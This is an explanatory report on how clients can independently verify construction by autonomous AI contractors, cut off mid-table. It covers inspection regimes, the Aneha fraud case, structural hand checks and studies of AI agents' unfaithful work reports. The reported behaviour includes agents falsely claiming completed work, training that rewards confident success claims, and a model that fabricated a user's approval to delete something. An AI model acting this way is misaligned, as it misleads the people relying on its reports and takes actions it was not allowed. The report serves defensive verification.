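# How to verify construction work done by autonomous AI contractors without relying on their reports

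## How construction work is checked today and what AI contractors now do

Construction verification means finding out whether a structure matches what the client, who pays for the work and must decide whether to accept it, ordered. This is difficult because most of the parts that matter end up hidden inside other parts. The client visits the site occasionally and otherwise depends on test certificates, photographs, signed checklists and monthly reports, most of which the contractor produces. Clients have long known this, and ordinary practice includes fairly well-developed ways to deal with it.

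That answer assumes human builders. An AI contractor is an AI system, or a firm run mainly by one, that designs, directs or carries out construction with little human supervision. As of December 2026, components of such a contractor are in use on real sites, and several companies are trying to combine them. Their clients will need to know which existing checks still work and which need to be supplemented.

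### Who does what, and who checks it

Besides the client, an ordinary project has a designer (an architect, engineers or both), who produces the drawings and the specification, which states the required materials, dimensions and tests. The contractor builds, mostly through subcontractors. An independent testing laboratory crushes concrete samples and pulls steel bars until they break. A public building inspector, usually acting for local government, checks the work against the building code. Clients can rely too much on the inspector's approval, because the code mainly covers safety and health. An inspector who passes a building has not checked that the client got the cooling capacity it paid for.

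Nearly everyone on this list checks something, so it matters whose check it is. Quality control is the checking a builder does on its own work. Independent verification is checking done by or for the client without depending on the builder's data, people or equipment. A good builder's quality control is extensive and catches most mistakes, but its results are still the builder's own report on its work.

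The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Procedures for Construction* (1995) covers federally funded projects on the main highway network. It allows only testers who work for the state or its agent to do verification testing, and excludes the contractor and its suppliers. The state can still use the contractor's own results when it decides whether to accept the work, but only if qualified people and laboratories produced them, the state's tests on separately taken samples confirm them, and a further programme, called independent assurance, has checked the testing itself. Independent assurance staff watch the testers at work, check the calibration of their equipment, or split one sample between two laboratories and compare the results. On any one project, an outside laboratory may do only one of contractor testing, verification testing and independent assurance, so that it doesn't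 check its own tests.

The *Construction Contract Quality Management Specification* (2025), the New Zealand transport agency NZTA's standard terms for its builders, makes the client the laboratory's "customer" even if the contractor hired it. The laboratory must also release every result, pass or fail, to the client and contractor at the same time. Otherwise, a contractor could see a failure first, order another test without telling the client, and forward only the better result. NZTA also adds random verification tests by an independent party beyond those already planned, focused on the riskier work.

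When and where a sample is taken matter as much as who takes it. *Quality Assurance*, an archived American highway guidance document, advises states to keep control of the time and location of verification samples until immediately before taking them. A contractor who knows in advance where the client will drill into a road can take extra care at that spot, so the sample may not represent the rest of the work.

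### Plans, stops and records

The inspection and test plan organises these checks. It lists what will be checked, when, by whom, by what method and against what acceptance criterion, which is a measurable condition that the finished work must meet. "At least 50 millimetres of concrete between the steel and the surface" is an acceptance criterion because two people with the right instrument will agree on whether the wall meets it, whereas they could disagree about "good dense concrete".

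Practice varies on who writes the inspection plan. For NZTA, the contractor writes it and the client's side approves it. The National Research Council's *Inspection and Other Strategies for Assuring Quality in Government Construction* (1991) described a different arrangement for American public buildings, in which the design, construction and inspection organisations agree on a common plan with criteria for accepting or rejecting work. The contractor generally has no part in formulating that plan but needs to understand it. The second arrangement looks much safer when the contractor is an AI, because a system that can write a 300-page inspection plan in minutes can also concentrate the checks where its work is strongest, even if nobody intended that.

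Some entries in the plan are hold points or witness points. At a hold point, work may not continue until a named party has inspected and released it. At a witness point, the client is invited to observe, but the work that follows may proceed, according to the Australian builder Hutchinson's quality manual, Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*. If the inspector is delayed, the crew must wait at a hold point but can pour the concrete at a witness point.

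The as-built record comes last, and consists of the drawings and data that state what the contractor built, as opposed to what the designer drew. *PC-QA1B Quality Management Requirements*, from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, rightly sets rules for these records alongside inspection plans, hold points and witness points. An as-built drawing that nobody checked against the structure may only repeat the design. NZTA requires that the client be able to read the contractor's quality records as they accumulate, and that the client keep the complete file when the contract ends. This gives the client access to the records, but the contractor still supplies most of their contents.

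### Why the checks come in stages

An inspection of a finished building can miss a lot, because later work covers earlier work. Concrete covers the reinforcing steel, soil covers the foundation, a floor covers the pipes and plasterboard covers the bolts that hold the wall in place. So guidance on hold points, such as the training material on contract administration from NCHRP (2022), an American highway research programme, ties them to activities that someone should inspect before the work becomes inaccessible.

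Construction work becomes harder to check each time it is covered. Until the concrete for a foundation is poured, a person with a tape measure and a torch can check the spacing of the bars. After that, checking the spacing requires a non-destructive test, which measures hidden material or geometry while leaving the work intact, but has limited depth and precision. If the test is inconclusive, the remaining option is opening up, which means breaking into finished work to see or measure what is inside. By then the foundation may be carrying three floors. Because opening up also damages the work, a client can do it in only a few places and must guess about the rest, as happened at Hong Kong's Hung Hom station after doubts arose about steel connections already inside the concrete.

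A client can't stop the job to check every step, so someone has to choose which steps to stop for. A National Research Council committee listed signs that an activity is "quality critical". It based the list on its own experience, not measured defect rates, but the list is still useful. It includes work that will be hard to reach for repair, work that depends on special processes such as heat treatment, work with a history of rejection, and repetitive work in which one generic fault would mean a great many repairs. The committee argued that early detection keeps the builder from adding more labour to defective work. The American highway guidance adds that inspectors should look at the component materials as they go in as well as at the finished product, since a smooth concrete face can hide defects behind it.

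### What machines and agents build in late 2026

Autonomous construction is furthest along in earthmoving. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company that former engineers from the self-driving car firm Waymo helped found, fits excavators with sensors and a computer. After a year of supervised trials, it began running them with nobody in the cab, a launch reported by Obando (2026) in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*. Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, lists the first jobs: a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt Construction, a site of several million cubic yards in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and 1.2 million cubic yards of sitework with Zachry Construction. According to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026), paid digging began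 in mid-August, and by late October the company had new contracts in Minnesota, Missouri and Georgia.

The machines clear ground, cut and fill, and dig the rough excavations that come before foundations. People do the rest. A site manager sets the initial plan, and the system works out its own movements and signals for help if it gets stuck. Crews arrange access, traffic and neighbouring work, and keep the equipment running. CapitalG, an investor in Bedrock, describes a future, still only planned, in which a contractor asks for an outcome, such as a site ready for its foundation, and the system sends out the excavators, bulldozers and trucks to produce it.

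Solar farms, which are large, flat and repetitive, are the other place where such machines were adopted early. Bechtel has used Built Robotics excavators to dig trenches on Texas solar projects and autonomous pile-drivers elsewhere, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics excavators remove 65,000 cubic yards of dirt on Southwest project*. *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Built Robotics machines were helping to build the solar supply for Meta's Hyperion data centre. In November the contractor MasTec said it would use Gritt's robots across its solar sites (Thibault, 2026, *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects*). Even where these machines operate, they still do a modest share of the work. On one site during Bedrock's trials, they made up about 10% of machine use, ENR reported.

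Autonomous machines first took on construction work whose results are visible from above, which is probably not a coincidence. A client who doubts the shape of an excavation can fly a survey drone over it the same afternoon. Fill is harder to check because each new layer hides how firmly the machine packed the one below. Verification becomes harder still when robots start assembling buildings.

All3, a London robotics company, comes close to putting design and construction under one AI system. In its funding announcement of August 2026, All3 (2026) describes a process in which design software produces a complete building model, factory robots use the model to cut custom timber components, and a legged site robot named Mantis "will soon" assemble them. The company expected to break ground on its first building, in Germany, before the end of the year. In October, The Infinite Loop's *AI is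 moving onto the construction site* (2026) gave early 2027 as the start of a housing project in Koblenz, and noted that people will do some of the building because the robots cannot yet automate every stage. The magazine is owned by the cloud company Nebius and relies largely on All3's own account. All3's figures are also inconsistent, with savings of up to 10% in the August statement and up to 30% of costs in the October article.

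Other projects are at an earlier stage. The architects Foster + Partners have funding to develop a fleet of robots and drones for on-site timber construction, according to *Foster + Partners unveils plans for robot construction project* (Peacock, 2026). Capacity (2026) reported in May that SoftBank was setting up a company, Roze, to build data centres with the help of robots, and that Roze had a target valuation of $100 billion but no product yet.

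In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents in Construction*, Samsami (2026) sorted published work into systems that monitor, systems that act physically, and systems built on language models that read, reason and plan, and rated each by the weight of evidence behind it. Samsami rated cameras that track progress or detect missing hard hats as mature, and robots as mature only for narrow jobs such as aerial survey. Language-model agents, which would do a contractor's thinking, appeared in design review, scheduling and contract work but were not mature in any of them, and Samsami calls them unreliable for safety-critical calculation. Samsami also cites a 2025 survey of more than 2,200 professionals, in which about 45% said their firms used no AI and another 34% said their firms were in early pilots.

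The verdict on calculation should be discounted somewhat, because it relies on a 2025 review that found almost no studies of language models doing structural calculations. It partly reflects what researchers had tried, using models that newer ones have since surpassed. *Zero-shot adaptable task planning for autonomous construction robots* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation, since its comparison model, GPT-4o, is now old. Naderi and colleagues gave small teams of open models a one-word role, such as painter, floor tiler or safety inspector, and had them work out what the robot should do. A team of four beat GPT-4o on most measures at a tenth of the cost. The scheme they borrow to describe autonomy is more durable. In it, a robot senses, plans and acts, and a person can keep or give up each function separately. On Bedrock's sites, the machine senses, acts and plans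 its own strokes, while people plan the job.

A full AI contractor would also take over that last part. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Building Company* (2025) describes a fictional one. A shipping container rolls into a field, a drone and a rover come out to survey the site, and an agent simulates every step of building a warehouse 10,000 times before any work on the foundation starts. A year later, All3's chief executive told The Infinite Loop that his company plans to do nearly the same thing, also using a container.

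### A hypothetical data-centre hall

Suppose, as a running example, that a client orders a data-centre hall from a full AI contractor of this kind. AI agents design the hall, order the materials and direct the robots and the few human subcontractors. Each morning the client receives a report of the previous day's work.

| Part of the hypothetical hall | Number | What it is | When it goes out of sight |
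|---|---|---|---|
| Bored piles | 120 | Columns of concrete and steel in drilled holes, which carry the hall's weight down to firm ground | As the concrete goes in; only the heads stay visible, until the floor covers them |
| Couplers | 2,000 | Threaded steel sleeves that join reinforcing bars end to end | At the pour, though the sleeve already hides how far each bar has screwed in |
| Concrete pours | 20 | Separate castings of foundations, floors and columns | The inside, at once; the surface, when finishes go on |
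| Wall panels | 40 | Concrete panels, cast in a factory and bolted on at the site | The inside, before the panel leaves the factory; the fixings, behind the finishes |
| Control system | 1 | Computers and software that run cooling, power and doors | The software is never in plain sight, and it can change after an inspection |

Each pour buries 100 couplers on average, so a client who starts to worry about them after the twentieth pour has about 2,000 already buried and no cheap way to see any of them.

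### What is different about an AI builder

The most obvious difference is speed. All3 says its process could halve building time and cut design from months to days. Those are the seller's figures, but suppose the hall did go up twice as fast. The concrete would still need the same time to harden, and its strength is usually tested 28 days after the pour. By the time the laboratory reported a weak pour, the contractor would have built twice as much on top of it. Independent verification that is merely slow on a human site can therefore come too late to be useful, unless the contract makes the builder wait for the results.

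Autonomous machines can also work longer hours than inspectors do. Sundt's director of innovation told ENR that the earthmoving on its project would have kept a team doing much the same task 12 hours a day, seven days a week. Bedrock has said its equipment lets excavators run 24 hours a day, according to Equipment World's *Autonomous Construction Equipment Startup Bedrock Robotics Lands $80M in Funding*, and All3 advertises on its product page that its assembly has no shift limits. An inspector who works 40 hours a week is present for less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours. If the hall's 20 pours are spread evenly round the clock, about 15 of them start when that inspector is off duty. This affects witness points most, because work can go ahead there if the inspector doesn't respond.

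Human crews make different mistakes on different sites, so a foreman in Georgia who misreads a drawing does no harm in Minnesota. Bedrock's excavators in both states depend on software from the same company, and so would the robots of any large AI contractor. They could therefore have a common fault, which is one error repeated across many items, sites or inspectors because they share a model, a program or a supplier. If the hall's robots tighten couplers to a wrong setting, all 2,000 may be wrong, and so may the couplers in the next client's hall. A competent person will find a fault present in every coupler by taking one apart. A fault that appears only under certain conditions, such as on wet nights or in one awkward corner, is harder to find because the bad joints are among hundreds of sound ones.

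Workers on a human site also notice problems that nobody assigned them to look for. The steel fixer notices that the bars seem thin, the pump operator knows the concrete arrived late, and the electrician sees the hole that somebody filled with newspaper. Most of them say nothing most of the time, but a contractor planning to cheat has to consider that any of them might speak up, and one who has made an honest mistake may hear about it from them. Inspection plans don't list these witnesses, so the plans won't show the loss when driverless machines and robot assembly crews replace them. The client then has to pay for some other way to catch what they would have noticed.

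In exchange, the client gets data. A robot can log the position of every panel, the torque on every coupler and a photograph of each before the pour, where a tired human crew might have ticked one box for them all. All3's funded project includes software to compare the structure as built with the digital model in real time, and the company lists inspection among the jobs that Mantis does. This is valuable quality control, possibly better than any human contractor has offered, but it is still the contractor checking its own work. Suppose a robot on the hypothetical hall has its own position wrong by 30 millimetres. It will set a wall panel 30 millimetres out of place, measure the panel from the same wrong position and record an error of zero. The file will have a time and a picture for every item and show no sign of the mistake. A bad sensor can cause this without any misreporting by the AI,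 which is a separate risk.

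## How often AI agents misreport their work

Researchers have measured misreporting by AI mostly in software, where coding agents already do long jobs alone and write a report at the end. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and start tests. It leaves a step-by-step log, so a researcher can compare each claim in the report with what the agent did. A report is unfaithful if it contains a claim that the evidence contradicts or does not support, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

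### A check of 435 reports

For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions whose developers had agreed to publish their logs. They took one report per session where they could, and kept 435 after dropping reports that were out of scope or that they couldn't classify. One author labelled each report by comparing it with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another checked the labels.

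A claim counted as faithful only if the records supported all of it, including its conditions and software version. It counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it identifiably claimed more than they supported. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful, and claims that the records couldn't settle stayed unresolved.

By this rule, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. A report with nine correct claims and one wrong count is included, so the figure does not mean that 37% of the work was bad. The data also come from early adopters working on public code, and Yang and colleagues don't present the figure as a rate for coding agents in general.

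The breakdown of false claims by type comes from a different sample, made up of 339 claims that users had challenged and the agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated success. The sample includes only mistakes that users noticed, so the mix among unnoticed ones could be different. The shares in the table add up to slightly more than 100% because a claim can belong to two categories.

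| Category | Share of the 339 claims | A case from the study | A similar mistake on the hypothetical hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported all changes in place after updating one form, but other controls on the page still worked the old way | "All panel fixings complete", with one side of the hall unfinished |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Six files plus four new ones became 14 | The report lists 20 tested piles and the test log lists 16 |
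| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it | The report blames cold weather for weak concrete, and nobody checked the mix |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A "healthy" result belonged to an older version of the software | The strength certificate for pour 6 appears under pour 7 |

Most of these agents had done real work. In one case, a user asked an agent to update a particular pull request, which is a proposed change waiting for approval. The agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded to the project's main copy, while the pull request drew on the contributor's own copy, so the pull request wasn't updated. The user found out because it still showed conflicts.

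Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's first real attempt. A contractor could make the same mistake by testing the hall's control system on a bench with simulated pumps and reporting that the cooling works.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the log. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims. The same model scored 80.42% when they just asked it to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught about 87% of the unfaithful claims, and about 9% of its alarms were false. That makes it useful for screening, but it can only compare a report with the log, so it would miss the hypothetical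 hall's misplaced wall panel.

### Other measurements

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes from 20,574 sessions in which a developer objected to something the agent did. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of these episodes. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of episodes fell, but the share involving misreporting grew. Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from these episodes, so the two studies are not independent.

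In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested models from eight families on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service tasks, where a program could check the final state of a database. The models failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 45% to 48% of the airline and retail failures, the agent ended by telling the customer that the job was done. Agents made such false claims in about 6% of all runs.

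In the telecom tasks, false claims made up only 3% of failures. The simulated customer could also check the result, which may have stopped some false claims before the conversation ended. This is encouraging for independent verification, but it comes from one setting with 15 false claims, and Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

Advani's other test used older models on tasks in email, shopping and payment apps. In 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent had entered "success" in a status field. Advani excluded two agent designs that entered "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome. An AI contractor's daily report could easily contain several status fields that always read "complete", and the client could learn nothing from them.

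Advani also asked other AI models to judge the runs from their logs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, apparently because confident closing language swayed them. FaithDetector did much better, but with a newer model and a more careful method, and on a different measure. So a client who has a second AI read the contractor's reports might get a good screen or one little better than guessing, and either way the second AI would be relying on the contractor's records.

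Some claims of finished work are unproven rather than false. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real sessions and found that agents had marked 186 of 322 to-do items (57.8%) complete without first checking the work after the last edit. Some of that work was presumably fine, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) indicates how much may not be. In a set of 1,750 runs across four models, one model submitted work every time, and an outside test accepted 44% of it. Jarmak's rule is that an agent's report can make work ready for checking but can never close it. This would also be a good rule for construction work.

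AI developers now publish their own measurements of misreporting in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. For its June 2026 card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave models the record of a coding job with an obvious failure, such as a failing test, and asked for a summary. Summaries that left out the failure were counted as dishonest. Earlier Claude models produced dishonest summaries more than half the time. Digital Applied (2026), a website that reviewed the card, reports rates of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

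Neither number measures how often agents misreport their work in ordinary use. Anthropic chose records in which an earlier model had misled the user, which makes the test hard, but the records were shorter than the failures it sees in practice. The improvement still looks real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that false claims of completion are less frequent than with previous models. Tang and colleagues used SWE-chat logs from January to April 2026, so their 37% probably describes older agents and may be too high for current ones.

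However, building a data-centre hall takes far longer than any of these tests, and tests may miss what happens on long jobs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in ways its pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and wrote new tests.

### Error, training and deception

An agent can misreport its work by mistake. Yang and colleagues describe one that added code to set up missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every instruction, because each began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it described but had not checked that the code worked.

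A second possible cause is training that rewards models for appearing to have finished the work. Developers train models partly by scoring their output, and Tang and colleagues suggest that those scores favour working code and confident completion over honest reporting, which is harder to measure. Nobody has shown how much misreporting this explains, but training can teach such habits. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts how software will respond. During training it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

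The third is deliberate deception, for which there is less evidence. In September, Anthropic described a case in which Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user giving it. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and no sustained strategic deception. These findings are only partly reassuring, because in some of Anthropic's tests the model was better than any other it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. An AI contractor could release its own hold points if it were able to enter an inspector's approval in a form.

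In Tang and colleagues' labels, the cause of misreporting is undeterminable in about 48% of cases, even with the whole conversation available. A client with only a morning summary and some photographs will be no better able to identify the cause.

The client doesn't need to know why a report is false to decide whether to accept the work. A bar screwed halfway into a coupler is equally weak whether the robot slipped, the model had learned to report success, or something in the system concealed the fault. The client can plan its checks for deception, the hardest case, by choosing late, and by itself, which items to check, and measuring them with instruments the contractor doesn't control. Those checks will also find honest mistakes. Checks designed only for honest mistakes, such as asking the contractor to look again and send a photograph, can fail in all three cases, as they would with the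 misplaced panel. Agreement among several AI agents doesn't prove the work is sound, because cheating can spread between agents and AI reviewers can share the builder's errors.

The cause matters more once the client has found a fault, because it affects where to look next. A wrong torque setting casts doubt on every coupler the robots tightened with it, and an invented approval on every record the contractor has written.

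### From software to buildings

The evidence applies best to the contractor's office work. The agents that order materials, plan pours and write the morning report for the hypothetical hall would be the same kind of system as those in the studies, and would do much the same kind of writing. Filing a certificate against the wrong pour is close to crediting a test result to the wrong version of a program. The rates of misreporting are much less likely to carry over, as there are reasons to expect both higher and lower rates in construction.

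Physical work adds sources of error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists uncertain sensing, inexact movement, wear, and consequences that can't always be undone. Yang and colleagues called a claim faithful if the software's records supported it, and those records usually came straight from the computer that did the work. On a construction site, the records depend on cameras and sensors that can be miscalibrated or faked, so a match between a claim and the records is weaker evidence that the claim is true.

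Mistakes also take longer to surface in construction than in software. The user with the faulty plugin discovered the problem on the next attempt. Tang and colleagues found that developers lost only effort and trust in 90.5% of their episodes, which the researchers attribute largely to people correcting agents before the damage spread. A client can't test a foundation that easily, and by the time a crack appears, repairing it may require breaking up concrete.

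A robot that tightens a coupler and logs a torque value has fewer chances to make loose claims than an agent that writes three paragraphs about a software repair. If most of an AI contractor's report consisted of such numbers, its rate of unfaithful reports might be well below 37%, but nobody knows whether it would be.

The nearest robotics research, *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), audits the programs that decide whether a simulated robot has completed its task, not what robots report about themselves. It uses "phantom success" for cases where the program gives credit for work that doesn't fulfil the instruction, for example because the robot only passed through the right position. Automatic checks on construction work, including the client's own, could make the same mistake.

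*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the physical world, covers the opposite problem, false alarms. It cites a study of simulated robot tasks in which even a detector that caught every failure instantly was no longer worth using once its false alarm rate passed 2% to 3%, because the harm from needless restarts outweighed the benefit. FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful claims in its test. At that rate, 2,000 sound couplers would produce about 45 false alarms, and breaking open the concrete for each one would do more harm than good.

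None of these studies compares a robot's or a construction agent's reports with what it built, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no published misreporting rate for either. The client for the hall therefore shouldn't use 37%, or any other figure from software, in a contract or a sampling plan. It can get a better figure by checking a random sample of claims from the contractor's first few weeks of reports, using its own people and instruments while the work is still exposed, and counting how many are wrong.

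## Checking the design and writing acceptance criteria before work starts

An inspection and test plan compares the work with the design, so it can't find an error in the design itself. If a drawing shows eight steel bars in a column that needs sixteen, an inspector who counts eight will correctly report that the column matches the drawing, but the column will still be too weak. An AI contractor may also generate the drawings, the robots' instructions and the inspection checklist from a single digital model, in which case they will agree with each other even if the model is wrong.

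### The Aneha case

Hidetsugu Aneha, a licensed Japanese architect, did earthquake calculations as a subcontractor for other design offices. For about eight years, until 2005, he made weak buildings look strong enough on paper. He altered the structural software's results, and sometimes the intermediate figures, according to *建築物の安全性確保のための建築行政のあり方について 中間報告（案）* (2006), a draft report from the government advisory council 社会資本整備審議会. The official inquiry committee, 構造計算書偽装問題に関する緊急調査委員会 (2006), counted 98 such buildings. Of the first 14 that engineers re-examined, the authorities ordered all but one demolished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Architect Jolts Trust in Japan Quake Safety*.

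These designs were all supposed to pass an outside review before construction, but reviewers at 29 public authorities and six private inspection companies missed the fraud. They normally had 21 days to review a large building, and the system was based on the assumption that a licensed architect might make mistakes but wouldn't cheat. Many reviewers also trusted any printout from government-certified software. When the ministry checked review offices across the country, it found that some had not taken the short time needed to look for abnormal values in the force diagrams, compare the member sizes in the calculations with those on the drawings, or check for error messages from the program.

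Site inspections didn't help, because the inspectors mostly compared the work with the approved drawings. The inquiry committee also heard that people on the building sites had doubts about the drawings but didn't raise them. So the human witnesses who would be missing from an AI contractor's site were not much use here.

The case came to light after the ministry received an anonymous tip in October 2005 that a private inspection company, eHomes, was keeping poor records, and inspected its offices, according to Nottage's *Re-regulating Japan*. An architect from a firm associated with Aneha also spoke up. eHomes had approved 37 of the 98 buildings, and Aneha called it a "soft touch". Private companies had been allowed to do this work since 1999, and a construction official quoted in The Japan Times' *Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation* said their selling point was speed. Aneha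 blamed pressure from a builder that supplied 90% of his work and wanted to use less steel, but prosecutors concluded that only he had acted fraudulently. His five-year sentence became final in 2008, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Aneha's five-year sentence confirmed* (2008).

Recalculation exposed other falsified designs. The former head of another design firm, called Something, admitted using false data for three buildings in Fukuoka but insisted that the calculations were legitimate. The Japan Times Weekly (2006) reported that the city commissioned new calculations, which put two of the buildings 10% and 15% below the minimum earthquake resistance.

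The advisory council proposed that designers hand over their input data electronically so that a third party could rerun the calculation. Japan then amended its building law to require a second review of structural calculations for larger buildings. According to GFDRR, a disaster-risk programme run by the World Bank, these include concrete buildings at least 20 metres high and steel buildings of four or more storeys. A designated body must complete the review before any of these buildings can be approved for construction. Under the listed criteria, a concrete data-centre hall 15 metres high would not need a second review, so a client who wanted one would have to require it in the contract.

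In JSCA's *建築基準法等改正一年経過後の実情について* (2008), the country's structural engineers complained that some reviewers applying the new rules demanded excessive calculations because they didn't understand the rules' purpose. JSCA's members were the people under review, but the complaint is plausible. A reviewer who is afraid of missing something will ask for more documents, and an AI contractor can produce as many as the reviewer asks for.

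A design check has to start with the loads, because rerunning a calculation with the same input can reveal edited output but not false input. In January 2026 it emerged that the utility Chubu Electric had fabricated earthquake data for the safety review of its Hamaoka nuclear plant. According to *浜岡原発の基準地震動データ捏造のはじまりと動機* (2026), an article from the Japanese campaign group 原子力資料情報室, the fabrication concerned the simulated ground motions, which set the shaking that the plant has to withstand. An engineer who fed those motions into a perfect model of the plant would still get a misleading answer.

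### Who recalculates, and how independently

Germany has used independent checking engineers, called *Prüfingenieure*, since the 1920s. The states license them individually. Traditionally, the building authority appoints the checking engineer and an official scale sets the fee, so a checker can't win work by charging less or being lenient. Some states now let the owner choose the checker for certain buildings, which weakens this protection. The checking engineer reviews the structural calculations, makes separate calculations to compare with them, and usually also inspects the structure during construction. The inspection is valuable because the engineer already knows which reinforcing bars the building depends on.

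British practice for highway structures changed after two steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction in 1970, one at Milford Haven in Wales and one in Melbourne. A government committee under Alec Merrison recommended independent checks of such designs. Highway authorities now assign structures to one of four check categories, numbered 0 to 3. In a Category 3 check, for complex or unusual structures, a separate organisation analyses the structure with its own calculations instead of reviewing the designer's. Someone who reviews another person's calculation tends to accept its assumptions and may not notice that a load was left out.

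Requirements for structural peer review in the United States vary by state and city. New York City requires it for very tall, slender or large buildings. The reviewer examines the loads, the design criteria and how forces reach the ground, then recalculates a representative sample of members. Sampling costs less than recalculating every member and works well for catching an error that a design agent repeats in every beam, but it is likely to miss an error in just one beam out of 600.

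The client for the hypothetical hall should probably ask for something close to Category 3 for the foundations and main frame, and could accept sampling for the rest. It can't count on AI law to require either. Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, finds that the European Union's AI Act does not list structures as high-risk critical infrastructure, and that the critical infrastructure entry covers management and operation but not design. American licensing rules cover the design indirectly, because a licensed engineer must be able to answer questions about the decisions in it. A client can check whether the engineer who signed the drawings can do so in an afternoon, by asking why the piles are as long as they are.

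### Checking a design that an AI produced

The checker should build a new structural model from the client's brief, the ground investigation and the drawings. It should not import the contractor's model, because a floor missing from that model would also be missing from the check. The checking firm needs different people and software from the contractor's. If it uses AI agents, they should at least run on another developer's AI model, although the two AI models may still make the same error.

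Both sides should agree on the calculation method and how far their results may differ before anyone sees a result. In Japan, some buildings that failed under one permitted method passed under another, or under the same method with different modelling choices, and the public began to doubt the standard. An AI contractor could try a dozen methods overnight and submit the most favourable result. The Japanese inquiry committee also learned that developers had kept changing programs after the government certified them, to fix bugs or follow new standards, so the version in use was no longer the certified one. The checker should record the exact version of every program that either side uses.

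AI designers add two kinds of error that need their own checks. A language model can output a fluently worded building-code rule without having consulted the code, so someone should look up every clause the design relies on. Samsami notes that agents also make many of their mistakes when one passes work to another. If one agent designs the hall's floors and another its foundations, the total load leaving the first agent's calculation must equal the total entering the second's.

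That comparison is an equilibrium check, and an engineer can do several of them by hand. A building that stays still pushes down on the ground exactly as hard as the ground pushes up. If the hall weighs 180,000 kilonewtons (kN) including its contents, its 120 piles carry an average of

180,000 ÷ 120 = 1,500 kN each.

One kN is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms. The checker should estimate the 180,000 kN independently, from floor areas, concrete thicknesses and equipment weights. If the pile loads in the contractor's schedule add up to only 165,000 kN, the design is missing 15,000 kN of load, perhaps the weight of a whole floor.

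Suppose the contractor claims a capacity of 2,000 kN per pile. Whether that is enough depends on which capacity the contractor means. If 2,000 kN is a safe working load, with a margin already deducted, the load on the average pile is within it. If it is the load at which the pile would fail, the average pile has a safety factor of only 1.33, and engineers traditionally want between 2 and 3.

An average also doesn't show uneven loading. If heavy generators put 3,000 kN on each of ten piles and the other 110 carry about 1,364 kN each, the average is still 1,500 kN, but the ten piles are carrying one and a half times their claimed capacity.

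A slightly better check allows for a load that sits off centre. If the foundation behaves as one stiff block, the load on a pile is

P = N/n + M·x/Σx²

where N is the total load, n the number of piles, x the pile's distance from the centre of the group, and M the total load multiplied by its distance off centre. The last term, Σx², adds up the squared distances of all the piles. Put the hall's piles in 12 rows of ten, with 6 metres between rows, and move the centre of the load 2 metres towards one end. The end row on that side then carries about 1,730 kN per pile and the opposite end row about 1,270. A real floor of that length bends, so local loads matter more than this formula allows, and it takes a full model to find them. The average also omits wind, earthquakes, settlement, and the chance that the ground is softer under one corner.

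Hand checks also work on reinforcing steel. A beam that spans 10 metres between simple supports and carries a design load of 50 kN per metre has a maximum bending moment of 50 × 10² ÷ 8 = 625 kN-metres. If the steel near the bottom of the beam sits about 0.7 metres below the centre of the compressed concrete, it must resist a pull of about 890 kN. A 25-millimetre bar of common reinforcing steel can safely provide about 210 kN, so the beam needs five. If the drawing shows only three, the contractor needs to explain why. Even with five bars, the beam could still fail in some other way.

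### Turning requirements into measurements

Once the design has passed its check, the client or its checker should use it to write the acceptance criteria, since a contractor would tend to choose quantities it already records. A useful criterion specifies a quantity, its limit, the method, the place and time of measurement, and who will measure it. The limits in this table are illustrative, and real ones would come from the checked design.

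| What the client wants from the hypothetical hall | Acceptance criterion | How a third party can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Piles that carry their load | Under a test load of 3,000 kN, the top of the pile sinks no more than 15 mm | The client's testing firm loads the pile with its own jack and gauges |
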